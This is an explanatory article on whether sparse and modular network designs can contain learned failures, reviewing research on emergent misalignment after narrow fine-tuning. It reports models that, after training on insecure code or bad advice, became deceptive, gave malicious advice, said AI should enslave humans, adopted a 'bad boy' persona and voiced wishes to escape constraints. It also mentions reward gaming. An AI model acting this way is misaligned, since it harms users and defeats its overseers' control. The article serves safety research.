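# Sparse and modular architectures as a way to contain learned failures in AI

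## What containment by architecture means, and the argument for it

A neural network computes its output from adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them using example data. The language models behind chatbots have billions of parameters. In the standard design, every parameter helps process every piece of text, so training on one subject adjusts the same numbers the model uses for all the others. A model can therefore learn an unwanted behaviour from a narrow dataset and show it in unrelated contexts. In the best-known case, called emergent misalignment, some models became broadly harmful in ordinary conversation after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) on insecure code.

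Containment by architecture is the proposal to limit such damage through the design of the network. A learned failure is an unwanted behaviour or capability that a model acquires in training, and it spreads when it appears outside the domain in which the model learned it. Containment means keeping the failure within that domain, or within a part of the network that developers can remove. Some researchers hope to achieve this with sparse models, in which each input uses only a small part of the network. Others build modular models, in which a chosen capability has its own part of the network. The failure may be a piece of knowledge, such as how to grow a virus, or a disposition, which is a general tendency in behaviour, such as flattering users or cheating on tests. A design that contains knowledge may not work for dispositions.

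### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per token, and large models can use tens of thousands. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model uses the final vector to compute a probability for each possible next token.

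A layer has two components. Attention moves information between tokens: in "the nurse said she was late", it can bring information about "nurse" to the position of "she". The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector by itself. Neither component replaces the vector. Each computes a result and adds it on, so that (leaving out some rescaling) a layer turns the vector $h$ into $h'$ in two steps:

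$$u = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h' = u + \text{FF}(u)$$

The attention step also takes in the vectors of earlier tokens, which the formula hides.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no computing itself. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later component cancels it. Each layer's feed-forward part typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons upstream outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1 and their results have to overlap. Researchers call this overlap superposition, the storage of more features than a network has neurons (or, here, dimensions).

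Any plan to keep parts of a transformer separate has to account for the residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) explains that each component's input is an exact sum of contributions from identifiable earlier components, and that all these contributions share the same dimensions. However cleanly a designer divides the feed-forward layers, the pieces still add their outputs to this shared stream, which every later layer reads.

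### How a mixture-of-experts layer differs

A network in which every parameter processes every token is a dense model. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model keeps the attention component and the residual stream but replaces the feed-forward part with a set of $N$ parallel feed-forward networks, the experts, plus a small trained component, the router, that picks a few of them for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard recipe. The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W_r$, which yields one score $s_i$ per expert, and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

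$$s = W_r x, \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

The layer then runs only the $K$ experts with the highest weights, the set $S(x)$, and adds up their outputs in proportion:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

If four experts have scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $K = 2$, the layer computes $0.64\,E_1(x) + 0.24\,E_2(x)$ and does not run the other two experts. Some models rescale the remaining weights to sum to one (here 0.73 and 0.27). *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the formulas with and without rescaling.

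Developers adopted this design to save money. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the sparsely gated layer, used up to thousands of experts but evaluated only a handful for each example, so a model could grow without a matching growth in computation. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs 8 per layer for each token, so it uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters at a time, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026). Cohere's *Command A+*, a commercial model from 2026, uses 25 billion of its 218 billion. If sparse models did contain learned failures, developers would get that benefit from a design they already use, which is a good part of the idea's appeal.

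The word "expert" can mislead, because developers don't usually assign each expert a subject. The router and experts train together, and some division of labour emerges. As Lasy and colleagues explain, a router tends to rely on a few experts and leave the others undertrained unless something prevents it, so developers usually add a penalty during training that pushes it towards using all of them about equally.

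### Three properties that share a vocabulary

People use "sparse" and "modular" for at least three properties, and a network can have any of them without the others.

MoE models are sparse in their activation, meaning that few experts (or few parameters) work on any one token. If a router ignored content and assigned tokens to experts at random, each token would still use only a sixteenth of the experts, as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but each expert would have to learn a bit of everything.

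A network has sparse weights when most of its weights are zero. A developer can achieve this by deleting the smallest connections of a trained network or by penalising connections during training. The remaining connections may still all be used to process every token, and they may not divide into separate modules.

Containment requires separate function, meaning that a part of the network does one job and a developer can change or remove it with little effect on other jobs. Such a part is a module in the proper sense, and it need not involve sparse activation. For example, a dense network could have a cluster of neurons that matters only for chess, even though the computer runs the calculations for that cluster on every input.

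Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, trained a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model named EMO because it wanted experts that organise into coherent groups and did not expect the usual training to produce them. EMO has 128 experts, 8 of them active, and its training restricts all the tokens in a document to a shared, smaller pool of experts. The resulting groups follow content more than grammar. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near full performance* reports that keeping only a quarter of the experts lowers performance by about one percentage point. The separation came from the extra constraint on training rather than the number of active experts, which is not unusual.

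### The argument and where it comes from

Stated as premises, the case for containment through sparsity runs like this:

1. Training on a piece of text changes only the parts of the network that were active on it.
2. Texts from different domains activate different parts.
3. Therefore a failure that the model learns in one domain stays in that domain's parts. It appears only there, or at worst a developer can cut it out by removing those parts.

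For experts, the claim about training is a matter of calculus. Training changes each parameter in proportion to the derivative of the error $L$ with respect to it. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of expert $i$, a single token contributes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = g_i(x)\left(\frac{\partial E_i(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \;\text{ if } i \in S(x), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = 0 \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

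An expert that did not run has no term in the sum for $y$, so it gets no update. The claim about domains, however, is an empirical guess about what routers learn, and most of the argument depends on it.

The hope that modular structure can contain failures is much older than transformers. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why so many complex systems, from cells to firms, consist of parts within parts, and answered partly with a parable about two watchmakers. Each builds watches of about 1,000 pieces. Tempus assembles each watch as a single unit, so when the phone rings, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces, so when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of a phone call each time a piece is added, Simon estimated, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

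Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, decent insulation between rooms and flimsy partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If temperatures initially vary throughout the building, each room settles to its own temperature after several hours, though large differences between rooms may remain. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Simon's two propositions were that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way.

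The short-run half of Simon's argument is encouraging for modular AI, but the long-run half is less so. Weak links between parts delay the spread of a failure but don't prevent it, and a failure has a long time to spread in a network that keeps training. The analogy between heat flow and gradient updates is loose, however. Simon also noticed an exception in his own example of the economy. Most industries link closely to only a few others, but consumption links strongly to nearly all of them, so he had to adjust his notion of decomposability. In an MoE model, the attention layers and the residual stream are similarly linked to nearly all the other parts.

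Machine learning took up the idea in 1991, when *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, proposed a system of separate networks that each learn a subset of the training cases. The motive was already a kind of containment: Nowlan and Hinton (1991) wrote in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that a single network trained on different subtasks at different times suffers from strong interference between them. They tested the design on recordings of ten vowels by 75 speakers. Given two sound frequencies per vowel, the mixture misclassified 15.1% of the vowels of speakers it had not trained on, compared with 23.3% for a single network. By the end of training, the gate gave nearly all its weight to one expert for each case, so each expert could improve on its own cases with little disturbance from the others.

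In the 1991 system, each expert was a complete network from input to output, so the premises of the containment argument were close to true by construction. In a transformer, the word "expert" refers to a smaller part of the network. Dozens of layers each have their own set of experts, with shared attention before every set, so most of that isolation is lost.

The most explicit recent version is a research agenda on selective modularity that a group of AI safety researchers published in 2025. They want developers to determine which parameters update on which data for a few properties that matter to safety, rather than wait for domains to separate on their own. The rest of the network would organise itself as usual. Their main tool is gradient routing, a training method that lets chosen data update only chosen parameters. One ambitious aim is a physics research assistant that can hold a conversation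 but lacks knowledge of human society, cybersecurity and its own situation. Another is to let a model learn to game its reward, confine that habit to one region of the network, and then switch the region off, in the hope that this also removes the general tendency. They also imagine access control, where different users get versions of one model with different regions enabled.

The group also acknowledged that imposed structure might reduce performance too much, and that capabilities might be entangled, meaning that a forbidden task and a wanted one need the same computation. They distinguish a capability from a disposition, but were unsure how to make that distinction precise or whether it would help in developing the method.

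### How quickly a hundred tokens reach every expert

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 128 experts per layer, and each token is routed to 8 of them at random, independently of every other token. How much of a layer does the fine-tuning leave untouched?

Judged by single tokens, sparse models seem to keep computation well separated. When two tokens each use 8 of 128 experts, each of the first token's experts has an 8/128 chance of being among the second token's, so the two tokens share $8 \times 8/128 = 0.5$ experts on average. About 59% of such pairs share none.

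But nobody trains on single tokens. A given expert escapes one token with probability $1 - 8/128 = 15/16$, and it escapes $T$ tokens with probability $(15/16)^T$. The expected share of experts that have received at least one update is therefore

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{T}$$

which is 48% after 10 tokens, 96% after 50 and 99.8% after 100. A hundred tokens is a paragraph of English. By then the average number of untouched experts in the layer is 0.2, and a fine-tuning dataset holds many thousands of paragraphs. Making the model sparser does not rescue the argument either, because the result depends roughly on the product $T K / N$. With ten times as many experts and the same 8 active, it takes ten paragraphs instead of one.

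A single update changes the weights only slightly, and the calculation counts the experts that change without measuring by how much. Its assumption of random routing is also false, because real routers respond to content. If text about one domain went only to a pool of 32 experts, training on any amount of it could change at most a quarter of the layer's experts. Whether that helps depends on which experts the other domains use. Two pools of 32 chosen at random would share 8 experts on average, a quarter of each pool.

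Lasy and colleagues measured how far routing in two open models departs from chance. They broke the models' internal activity into fine-grained features, each with a describable meaning, and took the 20 features that best predicted the use of each expert. Then they sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster, while a random set of 20 would spread over about 16.6 clusters. Each expert's features spanned, on average, 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. So routing has some order, but a typical expert serves many unrelated topics.

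They offer two reasons, and both weaken the case for containment. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, so training favors putting unrelated topics in the same expert. Second, the load-balancing penalty pushes the router to spread text from one subject over many experts, at least when each training step includes only a few subjects. If this is right, the experts that change when a model trains on bad code will also handle topics unrelated to code. The bad lesson won't necessarily transfer to those topics, since one expert can apply different operations to different inputs. Still, the premise that different domains use different parts looks wrong for ordinary MoE models at the level of whole experts.

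An MoE model also has shared parameters, which every token uses: attention, the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors and back, the router, and in some models an expert that is always on. Their size can be calculated from the published figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the shared parameters number $s$ billion and the experts $e$ billion, then $s + e = 30.5$ and, with 8 of 128 experts active, $s + e/16 = 3.3$. This gives $e \approx 29.0$ and $s \approx 1.5$, so the shared parameters are about 5% of the model and about 45% of the parameters active on any one token. Every training token updates them, whatever its domain. Even the router weights for experts that weren't selected get adjusted, because all $N$ scores appear in the denominator of the formula for $g_i$ given earlier. A developer can freeze the shared parameters during fine-tuning so that only the experts learn, but the shared parameters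 will already have been trained on every domain.

These gaps probably matter more for dispositions than for knowledge. Facts about viruses are useful mainly on text about viruses, so a network could in principle keep them in parts that run only on such text. A tendency to deceive isn't tied to any subject, so if training on one kind of data strengthens it, the change would most naturally occur in the shared parameters, which affect text of all kinds.

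### Two tests of containment

The experiments in this field use different models, datasets and measures of harm, and two tests make it easier to compare them. One asks how far a failure spreads. Measure the unwanted behaviour before and after training, once in the training domain and once outside it, and divide:

$$R = \frac{\text{off-domain effect}}{\text{on-domain effect}}$$

In an invented example, fine-tuning raises a model's rate of insecure code from 5% to 65%, and its rate of harmful answers to everyday questions from 0% to 3%. Then $R = 3/60 = 0.05$, and the failure is mostly confined to code. A second model with the same 60-point rise in insecure code and a 20-point rise in harmful answers has $R = 0.33$. Dividing by the on-domain rise matters because a model that learned little from the fine-tuning will also show little harm elsewhere, and counting only the harm elsewhere would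 make it look contained. When the on-domain effect is close to zero, $R$ is meaningless. $R$ also depends on which off-domain questions the experimenter asked, so values from different studies are only roughly comparable.

The other test is ablation, which means switching off one part of the network to see whether the failure disappears while nearly everything else still works. MoE models make this easy. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) lowers an expert's router score to the minimum, so that the router skips it and the remaining experts take up its share of the weight. It also switches off random sets of experts of the same size for comparison. Without this baseline the test proves little, since removing any set of that size does some damage. Even when the failure disappears and little else changes, the removed part may have been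 necessary for the failure without being its source.

A model can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a developer can train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. If the training data is bad, the failure may show up in every domain while the adapter is attached, which would make $R$ high. But deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly.

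## How a narrow lesson spreads through a dense model

Researchers have studied this spread most closely in models trained to write insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The fine-tuned model gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, acted deceptively and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) analysed the effect further in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*.

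The training data paired 6,000 requests for Python code with vulnerable answers, such as code that creates a log file any user of the computer can alter. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*. On one set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. If the rate of insecure code rose by about 80 percentage points, then $R \approx 20/80 = 0.25$.

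That value probably overstates the spread in ordinary use. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested narrowly fine-tuned models on 24 of the original questions, 320 questions about harmful subjects and 1,414 typical user requests. The original questions almost always produced the most misalignment.

Two controls narrow down what spreads. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment and found that GPT-4o stayed aligned when the answers contained correct code. They also produced misalignment with bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. In the other control, Betley and colleagues (2025) added a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on security, and the misalignment did not appear. A model can learn to write insecure code with or without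 that reason, so the coding technique alone can't explain the harmful behavior outside coding. The model seems to pick up something about the intention behind the code, which is closer to a disposition than to a piece of knowledge.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's architecture, so the original result isn't evidence about dense models in particular. But the effect also occurs in open dense models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Nature Asia names in its English release. According to the same release, it is unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, with different implications for containment.

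### Overlapping features

One proposal starts from superposition. A feature, in this account, is a direction in the residual stream, and the vector $h$ for a token is roughly a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by the strength $f_i$ of that feature:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, work out what happens when fine-tuning strengthens one of them. Suppose that training on insecure code moves the vector by an amount $\alpha$ along the insecure-code direction, so that $\Delta h \approx \alpha\, d_{\text{insecure}}$. The strength of any other feature $j$ is the inner product of its direction with $h$, so it changes too:

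$$\Delta f_j = \langle d_j, \Delta h\rangle \approx \alpha\,\langle d_j, d_{\text{insecure}}\rangle$$

For directions of length one, the inner product on the right is the cosine of the angle between them. Features close to insecure code get stronger, features at right angles to it stay the same, and features that point the other way get weaker.

In an invented example, a stream has two dimensions and three features: insecure code at $(1, 0)$, toxic speech at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and polite help at $(-0.6, 0.8)$. A token's vector starts at $(0, 0.5)$, which gives insecure code a strength of 0 and the other two a strength of 0.4 each. Fine-tuning adds one unit along the insecure-code direction, so the vector becomes $(1, 0.5)$. Insecure code now has a strength of 1, as intended. But toxic speech also rises from 0.4 to 1.0, and polite help drops from 0.4 to −0.2, though the training data contained nothing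 toxic or rude. In a stream with a third dimension, the toxic direction could sit at right angles to insecure code, and the same training step would leave the strength of toxic speech unchanged.

The measurements matter more than the derivation because the derivation is simplified. It follows the activations at one layer rather than the weights, and it assumes that every small overlap has an effect, when a later threshold might cancel the weak ones.

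Minegishi and colleagues found features with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break an activation vector down into a few active features out of many thousands. In each model they picked the 100 features that best predicted insecure code, did the same for secure code and toxic text, and measured how close the code features lay to their nearest toxic ones. They also fine-tuned each model on secure or insecure code, asked it eight open-ended questions such as "What is your wish?", and counted the answers that a GPT-4o judge scored as coherent but misaligned. The four dense models gave these results:

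| Model | Cosine, secure code to toxic | Cosine, insecure code to toxic | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |

None of the models gave a misaligned answer before fine-tuning. The two cosine columns show that insecure-code features are much closer to toxic features than secure-code features are. The secure-code features are about as close as chance would put them, since the nearest of 100 random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional stream would have a cosine of about 0.04.

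It is less clear whether closeness determines the amount of harm. Closeness tracks harm within the Gemma family, but that family has only three models here. Llama has the largest overlap in the table, yet it gave fewer misaligned answers than two of the Gemmas. Gemma-2 2B gave 56 misaligned answers after training on *secure* code, whose features hardly overlap with toxic ones, so something besides overlap must be contributing.

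A filtering experiment gives the account some practical support. Minegishi and colleagues mixed secure and insecure examples, removed the half closest to the toxic features, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, compared with 84 after removing a random half. The model still predicted insecure code about as well as after random removal, which suggests that the filter did more than remove insecure examples. But filtering by a language model's ratings of how harmful the examples looked worked nearly as well, with 59 misaligned answers. The researchers describe their evidence as mainly correlational because they have not moved two features closer together or further apart to see whether the harm changes.

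### Personas from pretraining

Wang and colleagues give a different explanation. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o and looked for features that became stronger after fine-tuning on bad advice. To find which of these caused the misalignment, they steered the model by adding a feature's direction to the vector of every token as the model wrote. Adding any one of ten features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made misaligned versions behave better.

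The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Several others relate to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including bad ones. A malicious character is more likely to give bad medical advice, so strengthening that character reduces the error on the fine-tuning data but also brings out the rest of its behaviour.

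Researchers also trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for insecure code or bad advice. The model received only a score for its own answers, with no malicious text to copy, and still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A score carries little information about how to be malicious in general, so the model probably already had a representation of general malice.

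OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice also weakens features connected with the model's usual manner. Restoring one of them, which is most active at the start of an assistant's reply, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model in the experiment. Suppressing such features in the original GPT-4o had much less effect, so they seem to protect against misalignment more than they cause it.

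Forgetting safety training during fine-tuning can't fully explain the misalignment. Wang and colleagues ran the same bad-advice fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version. Forgetting, the simpler explanation, may still play a part, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

If the superposition account is right, toxic features grow stronger only because they overlap with insecure-code features, and a network with more room to keep its features apart should spread the narrow lesson less. If the persona account is right, toxic features grow stronger because they help the model predict bad answers, and training will strengthen them however much room there is. The security-class control favours the persona account, since a teacher has as good a reason to write insecure code as a villain does. The evidence on size is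 mixed. Larger Gemma models had less overlap and less misalignment after training on insecure code, but after training on bad health advice the 9B model gave 546 misaligned answers and the 2B model 297. Both mechanisms could contribute, because features that belong to one character often occur together in pretraining text, and Minegishi and colleagues expect features that occur together to end up close together.

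Wang and colleagues also found that a model can lose the broad disposition but keep some of the narrow habit. Fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on correct health advice reduced its misalignment to 0.5% within 35 training steps, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than a model they had repaired with correct code. A developer who tests only for general misbehaviour could therefore miss the remaining fault.

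### Attention heads in three fine-tunes

Features describe what a model represents but not which components produce the representation. The choice of components matters a great deal in a mixture-of-experts model, because only the feed-forward layers are divided into experts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) examines attention, in which many heads each move information between tokens in their own way.

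Researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small dense model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. For each copy, they calculated the average difference in the residual stream between good and bad answers, using 50 pairs, to get a direction associated with misalignment. Then, for each of the 368 attention heads before a chosen layer, they put the head's fine-tuned output into the original model and measured how far this moved the residual stream in that direction.

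Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three copies. If each top five were a random draw from the 368, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001. To find out whether the heads matter for behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each copy's top five with that of the original model while the copy was writing. They compared this with replacing random heads from the same layers:

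| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent. Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three common heads from one copy into another. On fixed answers, the transplanted outputs had between 59% and 119% of the effect of the copy's own heads. So different bad lessons seem to affect behaviour through some of the same attention heads, and the heads do similar work in each copy.

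The experiment is small, however. The replacement test used nine prompts with 16 answers each. All three copies came from the same base model, and the answer pairs that defined every direction came only from the medical fine-tuned copy. A head's output also depends on earlier layers, so these heads may carry a misaligned signal that comes from weight changes elsewhere. The experiment can't show where fine-tuning stored the lesson.

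### Blocking the features, and the return of misalignment

If a few features drive the spread, a developer might be able to suppress them while the model learns the narrow lesson. Ordinary training doesn't seem to keep the lesson narrow by itself. Zhang and colleagues trained models on risky financial advice with a range of learning-rate schedules, and none produced a model that learned the advice equally well with much less harm elsewhere.

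Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, added an explicit penalty. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a dense model with 32 layers, and used steering to identify 20 features at layer 20 that control misalignment. Some of these features rise when the model becomes misaligned (the set $K^+$) and others fall ($K^-$). During fine-tuning, they compared the strength $z_k$ of each feature with its strength in a frozen copy of the original model. Averaged over the tokens of the training answers, the penalty is

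$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{orig}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^{\text{orig}} - z_k)^2$$

and training minimises the usual error plus $\lambda$ times this amount. If a feature in $K^+$ has strength 0.5 in the original model and 0.7 in the new one, it adds 0.04 to the penalty. If it falls to 0.3, it adds nothing. The model is free to change in every other way.

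The fine-tuning data consisted of bad advice or vulnerable code in six domains, with about 5,900 examples each. Without the penalty, fine-tuning on bad financial advice raised misalignment on unrelated prompts from 0% to 40%. With $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93% on average across the six domains, and by about 95% or slightly more with the best settings. The models still gave the bad advice they had learned, only 4% less often than before, so $R$ fell to roughly a fourteenth of its earlier value. Incoherent answers rose by less than three percentage points.

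Ustaomeroglu and Qu identified the 20 features from financial advice alone, and penalising the same features worked in all the other domains. Penalising 20 random features had no effect. This is good evidence that different bad lessons spread by a common route. It also shows that a dense network can hold a narrow fault without the broad disposition, at least for a while, so sharing parameters doesn't make the spread unavoidable.

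That success came from a single pass through the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 3{,}000$, it reached about 32% after two passes. The 20 blocked features stayed suppressed throughout, so the model must have become misaligned in some other way.

Misalignment most likely returned because the layers up to layer 20 had found other directions in the same stream with an effect similar to that of the blocked features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether the later layers, which the penalty doesn't reach, had learned to get around it. When they froze those layers, misalignment still returned. They then took a model in which it had returned and, for each token it wrote, replaced the vector at layer 20 with the one from the original model. Misalignment dropped to zero, though the later layers were unchanged, so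 the signal must already have been present by layer 20. A new search at that layer found other features that could steer misalignment, though less strongly than the first 20, and blocking both groups kept misalignment lower.

The fine-tuning data in this experiment rewards bad advice at every step, so training constantly pushes the model toward ways around the penalty. That push would be weaker if the data contained only a few bad examples among many good ones. But a penalty that works for one training pass may fail later, and a short test would not reveal this.

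### Consequences for a divided network

If bad training data strengthens a general persona, and that persona is a direction in the residual stream, then any component that writes to the stream can strengthen it. Attention can do this in a sparse model as well as a dense one. The blocking experiment makes this more worrying because training used a second route when the first was blocked, and a sparse model leaves a route through attention open from the start.

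If a developer fine-tuned only the experts, the harm could reach unrelated subjects only through experts that also process those subjects. Routing measurements by Lasy and colleagues suggest that most experts do.

None of these experiments settles how much protection sparse routing gives in practice. Minegishi and colleagues tested one mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b. It gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning, 11 after fine-tuning on secure code, and 81 after fine-tuning on insecure code. Of the five models in the study, only Gemma-2 2B gave more. The cosine similarity between gpt-oss-20b's code features and toxic features was 0.168 for insecure code and 0.076 for secure code, but they had a sparse autoencoder for only one of its layers.

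So a sparse model can become broadly misaligned from insecure code. But the fine-tuning covered both attention and feed-forward weights, and Minegishi and colleagues did not examine which experts changed or how the router behaved. gpt-oss-20b also has no dense version with the same training, so we can't tell whether a comparable dense model would have given more or fewer than the 81 misaligned answers.

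## Insecure-code training in sparse models

Training on insecure code can cause misalignment in sparse models like gpt-oss-20b, but sparsity might still reduce it. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, compared three models of differing sparsity and found less misalignment in the sparser ones. However, a larger study from May 2026 found the strongest misalignment in one of the sparsest models it tested.

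### Three models in order of sparsity

The workshop researchers fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B on insecure code and on unsafe medical advice, then measured misalignment with evaluations from earlier work. For each token, Mixtral runs 2 of the 8 experts in a layer, gpt-oss-20b runs 4 of 32, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128. Sparser models tended to show less misalignment, and the researchers proposed sparsity as a way to contain it.

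The study's abstract gives the direction of the correlation but not its size or the rates for individual models. Two researchers who later ran a similar test reported the workshop study's rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B as under 1%, even after fine-tuning all the weights.

Three models are very few for a correlation. If sparsity made no difference, three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. With three points, an ordinary correlation coefficient has to exceed 0.996 to be significant at the 5% level. The second dataset doubles the number of measurements, but they come from the same three models.

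Those models also differ in ways other than sparsity. Mistral AI, OpenAI and Alibaba built them with different pretraining data and safety training, and Mixtral is more than a year older than the other two. The sparser models also use fewer parameters per token, from about 13 billion in Mixtral to 3.6 billion in gpt-oss-20b and 3.3 billion in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The same correlation would therefore appear if misalignment depended on the amount of computation per token and not on how the experts divide it.

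A sparser model may also learn less from the same data. Each expert trains only on the tokens routed to it, on average a share $K/N$ of the total. If a dataset had two million tokens, the average expert would receive 500,000 in Mixtral, 250,000 in gpt-oss-20b and 125,000 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Common training algorithms offset some of this difference by rescaling small updates, and attention still learns from every token. Even so, a fair comparison would need $R$, not just the rate of misalignment outside the training domain.

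*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for emergent misalignment and applies it to eight open models. The paper excludes mixture-of-experts models because a LoRA adapter on expert layers is hard to compare with one on dense layers.

The workshop study also included an experiment that trained only specific experts on the misaligned data. This may be more informative than the correlation because it keeps the model the same and changes only which parameters are trained. If misalignment spread widely with attention frozen, that would show that a bad disposition can be learned in the experts alone. The abstract doesn't report the result.

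### Near-zero misalignment in Nemotron

In January 2026, two researchers tested a more unusual sparse model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, during a hackathon of about ten days. The model has about 32 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Each expert layer has 128 experts. The model also replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a compressed running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier token.

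The researchers fine-tuned four versions of the model, two on 6,000 examples of insecure code and two on 6,000 examples of secure code. For each kind of code, they trained a LoRA adapter in one version and all the weights in the other. They saved 34 checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training) and added the original model as a 35th. Each checkpoint answered each of 24 questions 50 times, for 1,200 answers per checkpoint and 42,000 in total.

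Hardly any answers were misaligned. In the insecure-code run with the adapter, each of the eight checkpoints gave between 1 and 7 misaligned answers, a rate of at most 0.58%. The average alignment score stayed within half a point of the original model's 96.4 out of 100. The other three runs had similar rates.

Chance is enough to explain the peak of seven misaligned answers, which the researchers thought might mark a period of vulnerability in the middle of training. The eight checkpoints average 3.5 misaligned answers each, and if that were the true rate throughout, at least one checkpoint would reach seven about 40% of the time.

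A few other answers may be a real effect of the training. When all the weights were trained on insecure code, 9 of 10,800 answers expressed a wish to be free of constraints. All nine were responses to the question about the model's one wish, and eight were in JSON, a structured data format. The original model and the versions trained on secure code gave no such answers.

GPT-4o's rate was 6% on 48 questions that the original researchers had fixed in advance, and Nemotron's highest rate is about a tenth of that. GPT-4o's 20% rate is a less suitable comparison because it comes from eight questions that the researchers selected for their interesting answers.

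The test has several weaknesses. A software fault prevented the planned repeat runs, so every result comes from one random seed (the starting number that determines the random choices in training). GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers from nine checkpoints, but the researchers checked answers from the other 26 by keyword search and manual inspection, which could miss harmful answers phrased in ordinary words. They also don't report how often the models wrote insecure code on coding tasks, so readers cannot calculate $R$.

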